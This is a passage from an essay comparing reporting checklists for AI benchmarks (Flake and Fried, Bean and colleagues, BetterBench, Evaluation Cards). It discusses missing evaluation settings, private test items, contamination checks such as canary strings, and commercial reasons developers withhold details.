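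Unlike Bean and colleagues, Flake and Fried ask whether researchers made a change before or after seeing data, and they ask for every analysis to be reported, which would reveal whether someone had tried several scoring rules. Bean and colleagues ask about changes only when authors adapt an existing dataset. Their list therefore wouldn't prompt an evaluator to report the new time limits and budgets in the Remote Labor Index, but Flake and Fried's fifth question would. Flake and Fried also address anyone who uses a measure, whereas most of Bean and colleagues' items address the people who build one. Most of that checklist therefore wouldn't apply to a company choosing benchmarks for a product launch.

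BetterBench is an earlier list, published in 2024 by Anka Reuel and colleagues. Bean and colleagues describe it as a collection of best practices for a benchmark's whole life cycle. Neither of the other lists covers as much of it. A psychologist who answers Flake and Fried's questions is reporting on a finished study, but a benchmark may stay in use for years while its items leak and its scores approach the maximum.

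Reuel also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on BetterBench among other frameworks. The team reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations and grouped them under design, preparation, execution, life cycle and publication. They then interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. Unlike the other lists, *Evaluation Cards* records whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test, and compares the results when several organizations have tested the same model. It also identifies the exact subset and scoring rule behind each score, because a score labeled "MATH" may cover all the problems or only the advanced ones.

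The team thinks earlier forms failed partly because they made extra work, so software fills in most of an evaluation card from published sources. As a result, the cards can record only what someone has published. They have no fields for decisions such as a pilot run or a change of plan halfway through. The team points to preregistration and similar systems for those, but Flake and Fried would consider some of them the most important decisions to disclose.

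### Do the lists help?

*Evaluation Cards* measures how much people report by applying its scheme to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum output length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the scheme covers. The paper also says that earlier documentation of this kind has not been widely adopted.

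These percentages probably understate what developers disclose, because a setting described deep in a technical report may not reach the databases the cards draw from. They also measure reporting rather than quality. Still, disagreements between sources suggest that the missing details matter. When more than one organization reported the same metric for a model, the results differed by more than 5% of the scale in 51.9% of cases.

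In psychology, the audits of journal articles from 2014 and of the scales in Many Labs 2 provide only a baseline, because they cover studies designed before Flake and Fried published their questions. Repeating those audits on newer articles would show whether reporting has changed, but not whether the questions caused the change. To test that, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between journals or conferences that require the answers and similar ones that don't.

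In such a study of benchmarks, researchers would need to code about 380 articles from before the requirement and 380 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in the share that give evidence of construct validity. This assumes a starting share of about 53%, as in Bean and colleagues' review. They would also need a clearer codebook than Bean and colleagues', whose reviewers agreed only moderately. Authors may learn to add a paragraph on validity without changing the benchmark, so the researchers should also check something harder to fake, such as whether scores predict performance on practical tasks.

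Evidence from preregistration suggests that disclosure makes problems visible without preventing them. Many researchers still changed their main outcome after registering their studies, but registration let others detect the change.

Benchmarks have improved in the same way. Dan and colleagues could repair SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its instructions and tests, and Blodgett and colleagues could criticize StereoSet because they could read its items. In both cases, someone had to spend a lot of time on another team's benchmark, and the benefit came only after the benchmark was in use. Asking the questions at the design stage would take less work, and Bean and colleagues recommend using their checklist both then and at the end. They also suggest including the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item.

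### Secret items

Flake and Fried ask researchers to disclose the wording of their items. Cobbe and colleagues went further and put every GSM8K problem online with its solution, which made the benchmark easy to inspect but also to train on. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models did significantly worse on new, similar problems, and conclude that contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores over time.

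Mazeika and colleagues instead kept 230 of their 240 projects private. They published the other ten, the code for the judges' software, the judges' instructions and the rules for choosing projects. They also checked that nobody could find the project descriptions through a search engine, and blocked certain websites where some of the human deliverables appear.

This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders can learn little about the rest from ten projects. If the ten were a random sample and a reader found no faults in them, up to 26% of all the projects could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). Ten items would be enough to expose a benchmark as flawed as StereoSet, where Blodgett and colleagues found faults in more than nine out of ten. But if only 5% of the briefs were impossible to fulfil, a reader who checked ten would probably not find one.

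Secrecy is also incomplete, because an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send the private items to that developer. Anthropic, for example, retains data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This is different from training on the data, but the people who wrote the items have to trust the company not to train on them.

Bean and colleagues recommend several compromises. Authors can publish most of the items and hold back a random set. If a model then scores 95% on 1,000 public items and 85% on 200 private ones, the difference is almost four times its standard error, a strong sign of contamination. Authors can also add a canary string, an unusual piece of text that marks the benchmark's files. Model developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it.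 The string protects only against accidental contamination, because developers can ignore it. It may also be missing from copies of the items on other websites.

Benchmark authors could also generate new items by a published procedure, which readers could inspect without knowing the next set of items. This works well for arithmetic problems but less well for floor plans, each of which needs a new client, a new brief and another professional's work. For benchmarks like the Remote Labor Index, the best compromise may be to let a few outside experts read all the private items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share they consider faulty. Authors could also release old items after replacing them.

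### Commercial reasons to withhold details

Model developers have less reason than academics to answer the questions. Academics earn credit for describing their methods. A prompt or scaffold that raises a developer's score may be part of the product it sells, and publishing a full list of settings makes it easier for a rival to show that the score falls under other conditions.

The figures from *Evaluation Cards* fit this account. *Evaluation Cards* compared cases in which a developer and an outside organization had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside organizations filled in 16.6% of the fields for basic settings, and the developers filled in none. The comparison doesn't reveal the developers' motives, and they may have published the settings in a form that the software couldn't read. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers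 usually have no second source.

Outsiders can change these incentives a little. The cards display missing settings next to the score, so customers can see what wasn't reported. Leaderboards could go further and refuse scores reported without settings. Independent testing avoids part of the problem. Scale Labs runs the human judging for the Remote Labor Index leaderboard, so companies don't judge their own models' work there. But the leaderboard still reports each agent's best result across different scaffolds, which favours agents tested in more than one. In the original tests, GPT-5 succeeded on four projects in one scaffold and two in the other, and its published score is the higher one.

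Stronger incentives would produce more complete answers, but not necessarily better benchmarks. Nadeem and colleagues could have used their StereoSet paper to answer most of the six questions, and the benchmark would have scored well under a scheme that counts completed fields. Blodgett and colleagues found the benchmark's faults only by reading its items one at a time.
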